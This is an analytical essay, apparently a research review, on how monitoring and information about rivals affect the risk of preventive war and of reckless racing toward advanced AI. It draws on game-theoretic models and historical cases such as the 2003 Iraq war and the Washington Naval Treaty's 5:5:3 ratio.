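Debs and Monteiro prove the general result that better detection makes war less likely and mistaken wars rarer. The effect is very uneven, though the exact percentages depend on numbers chosen for illustration. Between 20 and 80 percent detection, the chance of war falls only from 84 to 74 percent. It is still 72 percent just below the threshold, then drops to zero. A monitoring system that catches most hidden programmes might therefore prevent few wars, while a slightly better one might prevent them all.

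Below the threshold, T arms more often as detection improves. If D has not detected arming, it will attack only if it thinks there is at least a 42 percent chance that T is arming. That figure is the loss from war divided by the loss that war would avert (0.15/0.36). The better detection is, the more it reassures D to see nothing, so T can arm more often before D's suspicion reaches 42 percent.

Debs and Monteiro also let the game continue indefinitely, which makes small shifts more dangerous. T pays for its weapons once but benefits from them in every later period, and D suffers the losses from a war only once. With the numbers above, D still tolerates the smaller rise if T could start arming again immediately after a war. If a war would prevent T from arming for even one further period, D may find the smaller rise worth fighting over, unless it can detect arming about 94 percent of the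 time.

D could also try to appease T with a larger share. That does not always work, because D has to keep conceding that share, and the more it concedes, the more attractive it finds a war that would let it stop. Debs and Monteiro show that such an arrangement can fail even if both states care a lot about the future.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro took their title from Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary. Answering a question about Iraq in 2002, he distinguished things people know they do not know from things they do not even suspect. Debs and Monteiro treat the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a mistaken preventive war.

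After the Gulf War of 1991, United Nations inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme was more advanced than Western intelligence agencies had thought, and they dismantled it. The inspectors left in 1998. By 2002 the American government believed that Iraq was rebuilding its banned weapons. Inspectors returned that November and had found no stockpiles by March 2003, when the United States invaded. American-led investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. Saddam Hussein had apparently left some doubt about whether Iraq had banned weapons, partly because he feared Iran.

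All the conditions for a mistaken war seem to have been present. American officials thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would greatly change the balance in the region, expected a short and cheap war, and doubted they could detect a hidden programme. Iraq had no way to convince them that it was not arming.

Iraq fits the model less well in other respects. In the model, D can miss a programme but never sees one that does not exist, whereas American agencies in 2002 cited positive evidence, such as aluminium tubes that they wrongly believed were for enriching uranium. The United States had also favoured removing Saddam Hussein since 1998, for reasons that went beyond his weapons. If a hidden programme had been the only concern, each month of inspections that found nothing should have weakened the case for war. Iraq shows that mistaken preventive wars are possible, but one war is not enough to establish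 how common they are or how much each motive mattered.

### How well AI fits the model

Fearon and several other scholars have applied these ideas to *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks. Their papers appear in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. AI differs from the weapons in Debs and Monteiro's model in several ways, some of which make war more likely and others less likely.

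In the model, T spends k and gets nothing back unless the balance shifts, whereas AI companies invest because they expect customers to pay them. If this revenue lowers k to 0.01 in the large-shift example, the probability of detection needed for peace rises from 86 to 97 percent. If k is zero, peace requires certain detection. If the investment is profitable even without any military benefit, k is negative, and T builds even when it knows that D will see. A large shift then leads to war even without uncertainty, unless an attack would destroy enough of the profit to make building unattractive. Peace under perfect observation is the most hopeful result in *Known Unknowns*, and commercial investment weakens it. A government could forbid its companies to build, but it would give up the economic growth it hoped for.

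AI investment is also continuous, whereas T in the two-period game makes a single decision to arm and gains all its new strength one period later. AI developers release one model after another, and each may be too small a step to fight over. In the example, four steps of 0.1 would take T from 0.2 to 0.6, and no single step would be worth a war in that game, though a far-sighted rival would add them up.

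Contributors to the RAND collection disagree about how quickly AI could shift power. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks that economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based work by 2027. Fearon points out that even if AI designs a brilliant weapon, a state still needs factories and production processes to make it and trained forces to use it. These delays leave time for preventive attacks, but also for countermeasures, which are usually cheaper than war.

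In the model, D knows how much the weapons would add to T's strength but may not know whether T is building them. With AI, rivals can see that American companies are building, but they disagree about how much the result will add to American strength. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* expects China to closely follow American progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), or AI far beyond human ability, because American projects probably cannot keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to ASI. A government that sees every data centre but doubts that they matter has no reason to attack. If an unexpected result changed its mind, its estimate of the shift in power could jump overnight even though nothing new had been built.

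Intentions are also hard to read because the same AI model can serve office workers and military planners, and a rival may not distinguish a company from its government. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that after AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power.

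### What a nuclear-armed target changes

A state that attacks a nuclear power could lose its cities. If the cost of war in the large-shift example rises from 0.15 to 0.5, it exceeds the 0.36 at stake, and D tolerates the shift whether or not D can see it. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have in 2003.

Fearon goes further, arguing that AGI would shift power between nuclear states much less than people fear. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea and superior weapons of every kind, yet it cannot invade the country and depose its government. Before nuclear weapons, he writes, major wars resembled wrestling matches, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. Intense conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by running a greater risk of nuclear war, so a huge economic or conventional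 military lead helps less.

AGI would therefore need to enable a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the plan in advance. The defender could add decoys, randomise movements and cut its command systems off from outside networks. A state that faced excellent missile defences could smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities. Fearon accepts that AGI might improve the odds of a first strike and that states might respond by building more weapons, which would create new dangers. He doubts that a leader would attack when nobody can calculate the odds of success.

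His argument is persuasive against the assumption that AI will cancel nuclear deterrence, but it is weaker as a prediction of behaviour because governments act on what they believe. Mueller makes this point in the same collection, citing Japan, which launched a disastrous war in 1941 out of strategic desperation. He can imagine Chinese leaders feeling a similar desperation if they were about to decisively lose a race to AGI.

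*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that racing and preventive war rest on the same belief, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If it would, the United States has a reason to build it first, and its rivals have a reason to stop it by force. Both reasons are weaker if the advantage would be modest. A government that justifies its AI programme by promising lasting dominance therefore gives its rivals a reason to attack.

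Mueller also notes that governments could carry out a preventive attack on AI without open war, through cyberattacks, sabotage or assassination. Some of these methods cost little and are hard to trace, so they again let a government attack at low risk to itself, which nuclear weapons had seemed to prevent. But attacks small enough to hide will often do limited damage, and in the longer version of Debs and Monteiro's model, an attack is worth less if the target can soon start again.

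### How likely an attack over AI is

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, considers three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judges the probability of such a war to be low in absolute terms. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

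This reverses the usual picture, in which a desperate laggard attacks the leader, but it makes sense under the model. A laggard would have to attack a stronger state because of a forecast about a technology that did not yet exist. A state that already had AGI would know what it stood to lose, and it might expect the technology to reduce its losses in a war. If this reasoning is right, efforts to reassure the laggard before anyone has AGI address the smaller part of the danger.

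No state has had AGI, so the estimate is based on reasoning about scenarios and on comparisons with other technologies. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and neither country could reply with nuclear weapons. That record supports a low estimate for war between nuclear powers. It is weaker evidence about covert sabotage, which governments have used more freely.

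Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, draws on RAND's work in his newsletter *Import AI 430* to conclude that telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could have two opposing effects. It could help them prepare, but it could also make war more likely by convincing them that the balance of power is about to change. Clark regards this as a dilemma.

Patell and Guest place Burdette and Demelash at the low extreme of current estimates, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang at the high extreme. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rivals would sabotage any bid for AI dominance, and they propose basing deterrence on that threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* criticises their proposal and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI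 Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the race goes.

Patell and Guest return to the commitment problem, asking whether the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to do so. They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial once a state has become overwhelmingly strong, so an aggressive government could feign restraint and wait. Second, even if today's leaders are sincere, others may succeed them, or power may change what they want. The theory of commitment problems would predict both obstacles, which become worse as the expected power increases.

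They are more hopeful about a world where the adversary is unsure. It may doubt that AI can produce a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that Washington would use one to destroy it. If these three things are independent and the adversary gives each even odds, the chance of all three is one in eight. With a loss of 0.36, as in the earlier example, the expected loss is then 0.045, far below the 0.15 loss from a war. The United States would need to do much less to reassure it. In Debs and Monteiro's model, uncertainty about whether a rival is arming causes wars, but here uncertainty about what the rival will gain helps to prevent one, so some kinds of better information could raise the risk.

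## When information about rivals helps and when it harms

In Debs and Monteiro's model, better detection of hidden arming makes war less likely, because a state that expects its rival to notice has less reason to arm. But two states that learn they are neck and neck in a race may both take more risks to get ahead. Economists and political scientists have built several models of such races, most of which leave out war and concern a *disaster* that harms every competitor, such as an accident with an AI system that its makers cannot control. The same information about a rival might therefore reduce the risk of war and increase the risk of a disaster, or the reverse.

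### Why a close race is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

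A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is *enmity*. When e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that one leads by Δ. If the laggard lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average, where s is the leader's safety. To overtake, it has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly what it can expect to get. It stays behind only if

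s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can afford precautions up to that limit. Its safety is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

When enmity is 0.8, a leader ahead by 0.08 in capability chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. With a lead of 0.6, it chooses 0.75, and the chance falls to 25 percent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, it takes every precaution. At exact parity, it takes none, and disaster is certain.

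In this model, a policy that closes the gap between the leader and its rival makes a disaster more likely. That is a serious problem for keeping the peace through technological parity, but the result depends on strong assumptions: the smallest advantage decides the race, the winner takes everything, and each team sets its precautions only once. Armstrong and his co-authors also leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's success. Such a team might abandon its precautions however far behind it was, and a clear lead would then offer much less protection.

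### How much the rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues compare what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They assume each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ. Abandoning all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so if μ is 4, doing so makes up for a capability gap of a quarter of the range. The table applies their formulas to two teams.

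| Enmity | μ | Chance of disaster if teams know nobody's capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 67% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

In every row, risk is lowest when teams do not know whether they are strong or weak. They have little reason to cut corners on safety, since they might win the race anyway. Once teams know their own capability, only weak ones cut corners. A reckless team then wins only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ grows. If teams also know each other's capability, a reckless team can win whenever the two are closely matched, which is more common.

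The third row is an exception to the idea that secrecy between rivals is safer. When enmity is low and cutting corners helps a lot, a weak team that knows only its own strength takes large risks. If it also knows that its rival is well ahead, it may give up and let the rival proceed carefully.

Adding competitors usually makes disaster more likely. With enmity of 1, a μ of 4 and full information, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 23 to 45 percent, because the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is large, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be weak.

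Governments know roughly what their own companies can do, and they spy on each other, so complete ignorance is not an option. In practice, they can choose how much to add to what rivals already know. The right amount depends partly on how much a small lead is worth.

### How much a small lead is worth

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study two states instead of teams and add an element of luck. A state's chance of winning is

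1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two states' scores and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. If one state leads by 0.1, its chance of winning is about 52 percent when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6 and 99 percent when m is 50.

Publishing both states' capabilities leads them to compete less if they turn out to be far apart, and to cut corners if they turn out to be close. Which effect is larger, averaged over all possible gaps in capability, depends on decisiveness.

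- When decisiveness is high and enmity is also high, publishing capabilities raises the average risk. Any small advantage is then worth taking, so close rivals abandon their precautions.
- When decisiveness is lower, publishing them lowers the average risk. Even close rivals gain little from cutting corners, and the benefit of discovering a wide gap remains.
- When decisiveness is close to zero, it makes no difference, because neither state sacrifices any safety.

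In an example with enmity of 0.9, the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. These results are averages, and a government considering openness does not know what it will reveal. It might learn that it is comfortably ahead, or that its rival is a month behind.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think that a race is more decisive when researchers understand how effort turns into results, as they do when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If scaling laws continue to hold, much of AI development fits that description, and publishing exact capabilities could be dangerous. Unexpected breakthroughs would make the race less decisive. Atomic bomb research went from unpredictable to predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the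 American government could forecast how long the work would take, and it sped up the project.

The bomb also shows that a lack of information can do harm. Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. The United States was far ahead of Germany, and good evidence of its lead might have slowed the American programme.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with four other cases.

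| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals keep capabilities private | South Africa's secret nuclear programme led to no race | The United States overestimated the Soviet missile programme and built many missiles |
| Rivals know each other's capabilities | The launch of Sputnik in 1957 began the space race | Most states that know they are far behind accept the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

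The missile case is less convincing than it looks. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev claimed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds by 1959. By 1961 the United States knew it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Yet it had more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The harm in these cases was also mainly expense and tension, whereas the model is about accidents, so the cases help to explain the theory but do little to test it.

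Two further results complicate the idea that a wide gap is safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races become more dangerous when the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. Each state bears all the lost speed from its own caution, but its rival's carelessness can still cause a disaster. This seems closer to AI, where every developer runs risky systems. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022) considers when states deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. But when enmity is high, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. Near-parity is therefore the most dangerous condition in some models of a race, while a desperate laggard is the main danger in others.

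### Seeing that a rival has stopped

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its precautions once and cannot respond to what the other does next. But the main reason to monitor an agreement is to be able to respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can respond to each other. Each develops a technology at full speed until it decides to stop for good. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. As long as either firm pushes the frontier forward, there is a risk of a disaster that would end all profits.

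If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race cannot go beyond the point where a firm would stop if its rival were standing still. At that point, the risk of disaster has risen to match the proportional gain in profit from going further. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

If the news travels slowly, the firm that stops first loses ground, and the risk continues until its rival notices. With slow enough detection, racing forever becomes self-fulfilling. There is then an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there are others in which both stop. In a simple version of the model, the endless race is possible when the rate of detection is below

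rα / (λ − α + β).

Here r is the rate at which firms discount the future, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the rate of disaster. With Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative values (r = 0.1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and λ = 1), the threshold is 1/15. If the unit of time is a year, the endless race is possible only if detection takes more than 15 years on average. The threshold is so low because the example assumes about a 63 percent chance of disaster in each year of racing.

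When detection is fast enough, the race always ends, but each firm would like to stop second and keep a small lead. This creates a *war of attrition*, in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. Since the second to stop gains only what it can build before the news arrives, quick detection leaves little to gain by holding out. The expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay in detection.

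The results change a lot if each firm thinks the other might be a type that never stops. Firms can cooperate by stopping together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and trust the other to follow. Faster monitoring helps the firm that stops first, because a reasonable rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine the agreed date, because each firm loses little by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped.

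With the same values and about an 8 percent chance that the rival is reasonable, the two rivals can stop together if detection takes slightly more than about 2.3 years on average. If the average falls below that, every equilibrium is an endless race. Cooperation becomes possible again only when detection takes less than about seven months. The exact figures depend on an artificial example, but they show that a modest improvement in monitoring can leave two suspicious rivals worse off.

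### Keeping a mutual slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this voluntarily. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a constant fraction, g, of full speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster. *Pacing* means developing only as fast as safety research allows.

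Firms always race when the danger is small, and each has its own reasons to pace when it is large. At intermediate levels of danger, both racing and pacing are possible, and pacing lasts because each firm expects the other to race if it cheats.

That threat is weaker if a firm can hide its progress. Suppose rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, L years after building it. A firm that cheats can then race unseen for L years and gain a lead of L(1 − g) years of full-speed progress. If g is 0.5 and L is 1, it gains six months of full-speed progress before its rival reacts.

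The table applies the paper's formulas to an example in which the risk of disaster is constant whenever capability exceeds safety. Firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Full-speed progress raises a firm's profits at 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent.

| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety research | Longest delay at which pacing can last |
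|---|---|
| 2% | None: firms race even without a delay |
| 3% | About 6 months |
| 5% | About 2.6 years |
| 10% | About 8.9 years |
| 20% | Any delay |

Firms can tolerate longer delays in learning about rivals' progress when the danger is greater, because a firm that cheats also endangers itself. Even excellent monitoring could therefore fail if firms disagree about the danger. If one side thinks the yearly risk is 2 percent and the other thinks it is 10 percent, the first still wants to race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, track their internal progress. But racing remains an equilibrium at every delay in their model, so transparency can make cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

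The recommendation does not contradict Armstrong and his co-authors, because they study rivals who learn each other's position before making a single, final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh study rivals who can see and respond to each other's behaviour. A state that knows a rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too, but if it knows a rival is only a month behind, it has a reason to hurry, unless there is already an agreement to protect.

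### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh note in both papers that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China, but they do not model that competition. The basic logic of restraint should carry over: a state will find it easier to slow down if its rival can see this quickly and has a reason to do the same. Other parts of their results may not carry over.

- States care about relative power. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, both firms gain if they advance equally. If equal progress brings two states no net benefit, the level of danger below which they can only race falls to zero. Mutual restraint is then worth having at any level of risk, although each state is still tempted to cheat.
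- States also care about more than profit. The firms lose only their future earnings in a disaster, whereas a government would also lose citizens. This should make restraint easier.
- States can attack. A firm in these models can only race, slow down or stop. A state that discovers quickly that it is losing could start a preventive war, so fast monitoring might prevent a disaster and still cause a war.
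- States can resume. In *Racing to Ruin* a firm that stops can never restart, but no government can promise that. Fudenberg and Koh point out that their limit on the race no longer holds if stopping is reversible. The threat of resuming could then support earlier restraint or a longer race.
- States act through others. A rival has to believe that a government can make its companies and armed forces slow down.

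Signals in these models are also more reliable than in real life. Monitors may be late, but they never mistake a temporary pause for a permanent stop, and nobody fakes a stop.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Companies mainly fear that an inspector will leak trade secrets, while states also fear that what an inspector learns will help an enemy attack them. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this *transparency-security trade-off* is the main obstacle to arms control. An agreement needs enough monitoring to deter cheating, but not so much that it gives the other side too great a military advantage. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

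In their model, one state could arm and another would like to stop it. The state that could arm keeps a deal if

δ[q + τ(1 − q)]S ≥ δqG − k.

As in the last section, δ is the weight on the next period and k is the cost of arming. The chance that one period of effort produces the new weapons is q, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it limits the reward for compliance. G is what the new weapons would be worth compared with being caught. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain.

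If δ is 0.9, q is 0.1, S is 0.5, G is 3 and k is 0.05, detection has to be at least 43 percent likely in each period to deter cheating. Suppose that spies and satellites give only a 25 percent chance of detection and that inspectors would raise it to 60 percent, which is enough. But if the inspectors also learn where to strike, the monitoring state may expect to gain more from attacking than from keeping the deal. The other state will then refuse to admit them.

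Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes from three periods, whose arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. In their view, the doubts that this left contributed to the war of 2003.
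- Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without them. The most successful agreements covered large warships, which spies could count.
- During the Cold War, the trade-off came up in virtually every negotiation between the superpowers. Most of their agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. They accepted inspections in the rare cases where these seemed to reveal little else.

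The pattern across such different cases is good evidence that the trade-off matters, but it is harder to show that it matters more than anything else. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents have a strong case only because adequate inspections are so revealing. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, an article from Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's global policy institute, argues that rivals must first be willing in principle to strike a deal, which they do not seem to be today. If so, better inspection methods will help only once rivals become willing.

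AI makes the trade-off worse because the same technology has civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, start from the difficulty that states want to limit weapons without giving up valuable civilian products. They argue that the effect on cooperation depends on two features of a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use, which determines how closely they have to look. The other is how deeply the technology runs through a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how much else they will see. Their comparison of modern weapons technologies suggests that cooperation is hardest when the uses look alike and the technology is everywhere. Such comparisons rely on researchers' judgements about each technology, but the argument fits AI uncomfortably well. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell military from civilian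 work on the same chips might learn a great deal about both. Some engineers hope to prove particular facts about a chip's work without revealing the rest. (See *Checking what other states are doing in AI*.)

The trade-off is especially awkward for anyone who wants to manage the balance of power, because comparing the strength of two states requires knowing what each can do. This is the information both most want to hide, and in a close and decisive race it may also make them most reckless. By contrast, an inspector checking a narrow rule, such as a limit on the size of training runs, may need to learn only whether a state has broken it.

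### Who learns what, and how soon

The predictions below hold under the assumptions of each model or study, and several of them concern firms.

| Information | Who learns it | When | Predicted effect | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' capabilities, which turn out to be close | Both rivals | Before they choose their precautions | More risk of disaster, above all if small leads are decisive and enmity is high | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues |
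| Both sides' capabilities, which turn out to be far apart | Both rivals | Before they choose their precautions | Less risk, unless the laggard is desperate | Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues; Stafford and colleagues |
| A state's own capability | That state alone | Before it chooses its precautions | At least as much risk as if it did not know | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
| A rival has stopped | The other firm | Very slowly | An endless race becomes possible | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* |
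| A rival has stopped | The other firm, which trusts it to be reasonable | Quickly | A short war of attrition, then both stop | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* |
| A rival has stopped | The other firm, which has strong doubts about it | Somewhat faster than before | An agreement to stop together may collapse | Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* |
| Progress inside a company | Its rival | Before release | A mutual slowdown is easier to keep, if both think the danger is serious enough | Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* |
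| Military secrets beyond what a treaty covers | The inspecting state | During inspections | The inspected state refuses, or the inspecting state breaks the deal | Coe and Vaynman |
| Civilian and military uses that look alike | Inspectors | Only after a close look | Cooperation is hardest if the technology is also widespread | Vaynman and Volpe |

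## Past attempts to fix ratios between powers

According to Coe and Vaynman's history of arms control, the interwar agreements that worked best limited large warships, which spies could count. The first was the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five great powers fixed the relative strength of their main fleets. Half a century later, the United States and the Soviet Union began to limit their missiles in a similar way. Neither arrangement lasted, but they are the nearest precedents for holding a technological balance at an agreed level.

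### The Washington ratio

The treaty mainly limited *capital ships*, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. In November 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan all had expensive plans to build more of them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference that month by listing the ships he wanted each navy to scrap. The table gives the agreed tonnages, from the treaty text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the series *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

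| | Capital ships kept at first | Eventual ceiling | Ceiling as a share of America's | Ceiling for aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 525,000 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Britain | about 560,000 | 525,000 | 100% | 135,000 |
| Japan | about 300,000 | 315,000 | 60% | 81,000 |
| France | about 220,000 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |
| Italy | about 180,000 | 175,000 | 33% | 60,000 |

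People usually write the ratio as 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, although 1.67 would be more exact for France and Italy. The powers would reach it only gradually, as they replaced old ships.

The negotiators defined a ship's "standard displacement" as its weight with crew, weapons and stores but without fuel, in tons of 2,240 pounds. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, so a ton in one navy was worth about as much as a ton in another. With a few exceptions, nobody could start building a capital ship for ten years, and each ship had to serve twenty years before a new one could replace it.

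### How Japan came to accept 60 percent

Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of American strength. Its planners reckoned that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed about one and a half times the defender's strength. At 70 percent, the American advantage would be 1.43 to 1, just short of that threshold. At 60 percent, it would be 1.67 to 1. The planners therefore believed that Japan might win a war at 70 percent but would probably lose one at 60 percent.

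The senior Japanese delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, tried to narrow the gap another way. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, he asked the other powers to freeze their fortifications and bases in the Pacific. Hawaii was exempt, but the United States could not strengthen Guam or the Philippines, so an American fleet would reach Japanese waters with no well-equipped base nearby. If the fleet lost a tenth of its strength on the way, its advantage would fall from 1.67 to 1 to 1.5 to 1. Japan got a version of the freeze and kept a new battleship, the *Mutsu*, and the Americans got their ratio. The two sides had bargained over bases as well as tonnage because both would affect who won a war near Japan.

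Hughes also had secret help from Herbert Yardley, a former code clerk whose hidden bureau in New York read Japanese diplomatic telegrams. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, Tokyo cabled its delegates on 28 November 1921 that they could accept 5:5:3 if pressed. Yardley's staff had translated the message by 2 December. Hughes kept pressing, and Japan gave way about a week later.

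*The Black Chamber* (2021), by the National Security Agency, is more cautious about the bureau's work. Some translations arrived late and covered what newspapers had already reported, though even these helped to show which reports were true. The codebreakers probably helped Hughes hold Japan to 60 percent instead of something between 60 and 70. The treaty was possible without them, because Japan already wanted a pause in battleship building. Yardley later told his story in a best-selling book, which showed the Japanese how the Americans had known Japan's limit.

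### Watching the fleets

The treaty provided for no inspections. Each power had to tell the others when it authorised, began and completed a replacement ship, and to give its displacement and main dimensions. Beyond that, navies relied on what they could find out for themselves. Mark Munson, an American naval officer, describes how US Navy attachés in Tokyo visited dockyards when they could, cultivated talkative acquaintances and read the press. American naval intelligence found about 95 percent of the information it sought in Japanese publications.

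These methods were good enough for battleships, which took years to build in a few well-known yards, but they were less reliable on details. The Americans often did not know the exact tonnage of Japanese ships because Japan's navy ministry misled them. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers were well above the treaty's 10,000-ton limit, although an extra thousand tons on a cruiser changed the balance very little.

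American intelligence did much worse at judging how well Japan's navy would fight, and knowing the tonnage of every ship would not have corrected its mistakes. Munson notes that analysts missed Japanese successes in devising tactics and dismissed the threat from Japanese naval aviation, partly because they held racist beliefs about Japanese mechanical ability.

The treaty's requirement to report new ships was still useful. In 1937, after the treaty had expired, Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, and hid its true size and guns from the Americans until well into the Second World War.

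### Competition in cruisers

The treaty capped the size of each cruiser but not how many a navy could have, and it set no total limit on destroyers or submarines. France would not accept a low limit on submarines, so Britain would not limit the ships that hunted them. Navies then competed in the most useful ships whose numbers the treaty had not limited, and they soon treated the maximum for a cruiser, 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, as the standard design.

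A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on limits for smaller ships. Britain wanted to keep 70 cruisers, the United States wanted to extend the 10:10:6 ratio to smaller ships, and Japan again wanted 70 percent. Before the London conference of 1930, the Japanese cabinet resolved to demand 70 percent both in heavy cruisers and in smaller ships as a whole, according to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*.

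The compromise in London gave Japan 69.75 percent of American strength overall but only a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers. To make this easier to accept, the Americans agreed to finish their last heavy cruisers slowly, so that Japan would have 72.2 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers in 1935. This got the treaty signed, but Japan's share would begin to fall just as the next conference was due.

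### Why Japan left

In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty. It walked out of the next London conference in January 1936 after demanding a "common upper limit", or equal ceilings for the three largest navies. The Americans replied, in a statement archived on ibiblio, that the powers had different needs and that equal navies would make Japan superior.

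The United States and Japan both had a reasonable case, and no ratio could protect each of them against what it feared. If the United States has five units of strength and must keep two in the Atlantic, a 5:3 ratio makes the two navies equal in the Pacific, while 5:5 gives Japan five units there against three. But if the United States can bring its whole fleet to the Pacific, 5:3 leaves Japan badly outnumbered.

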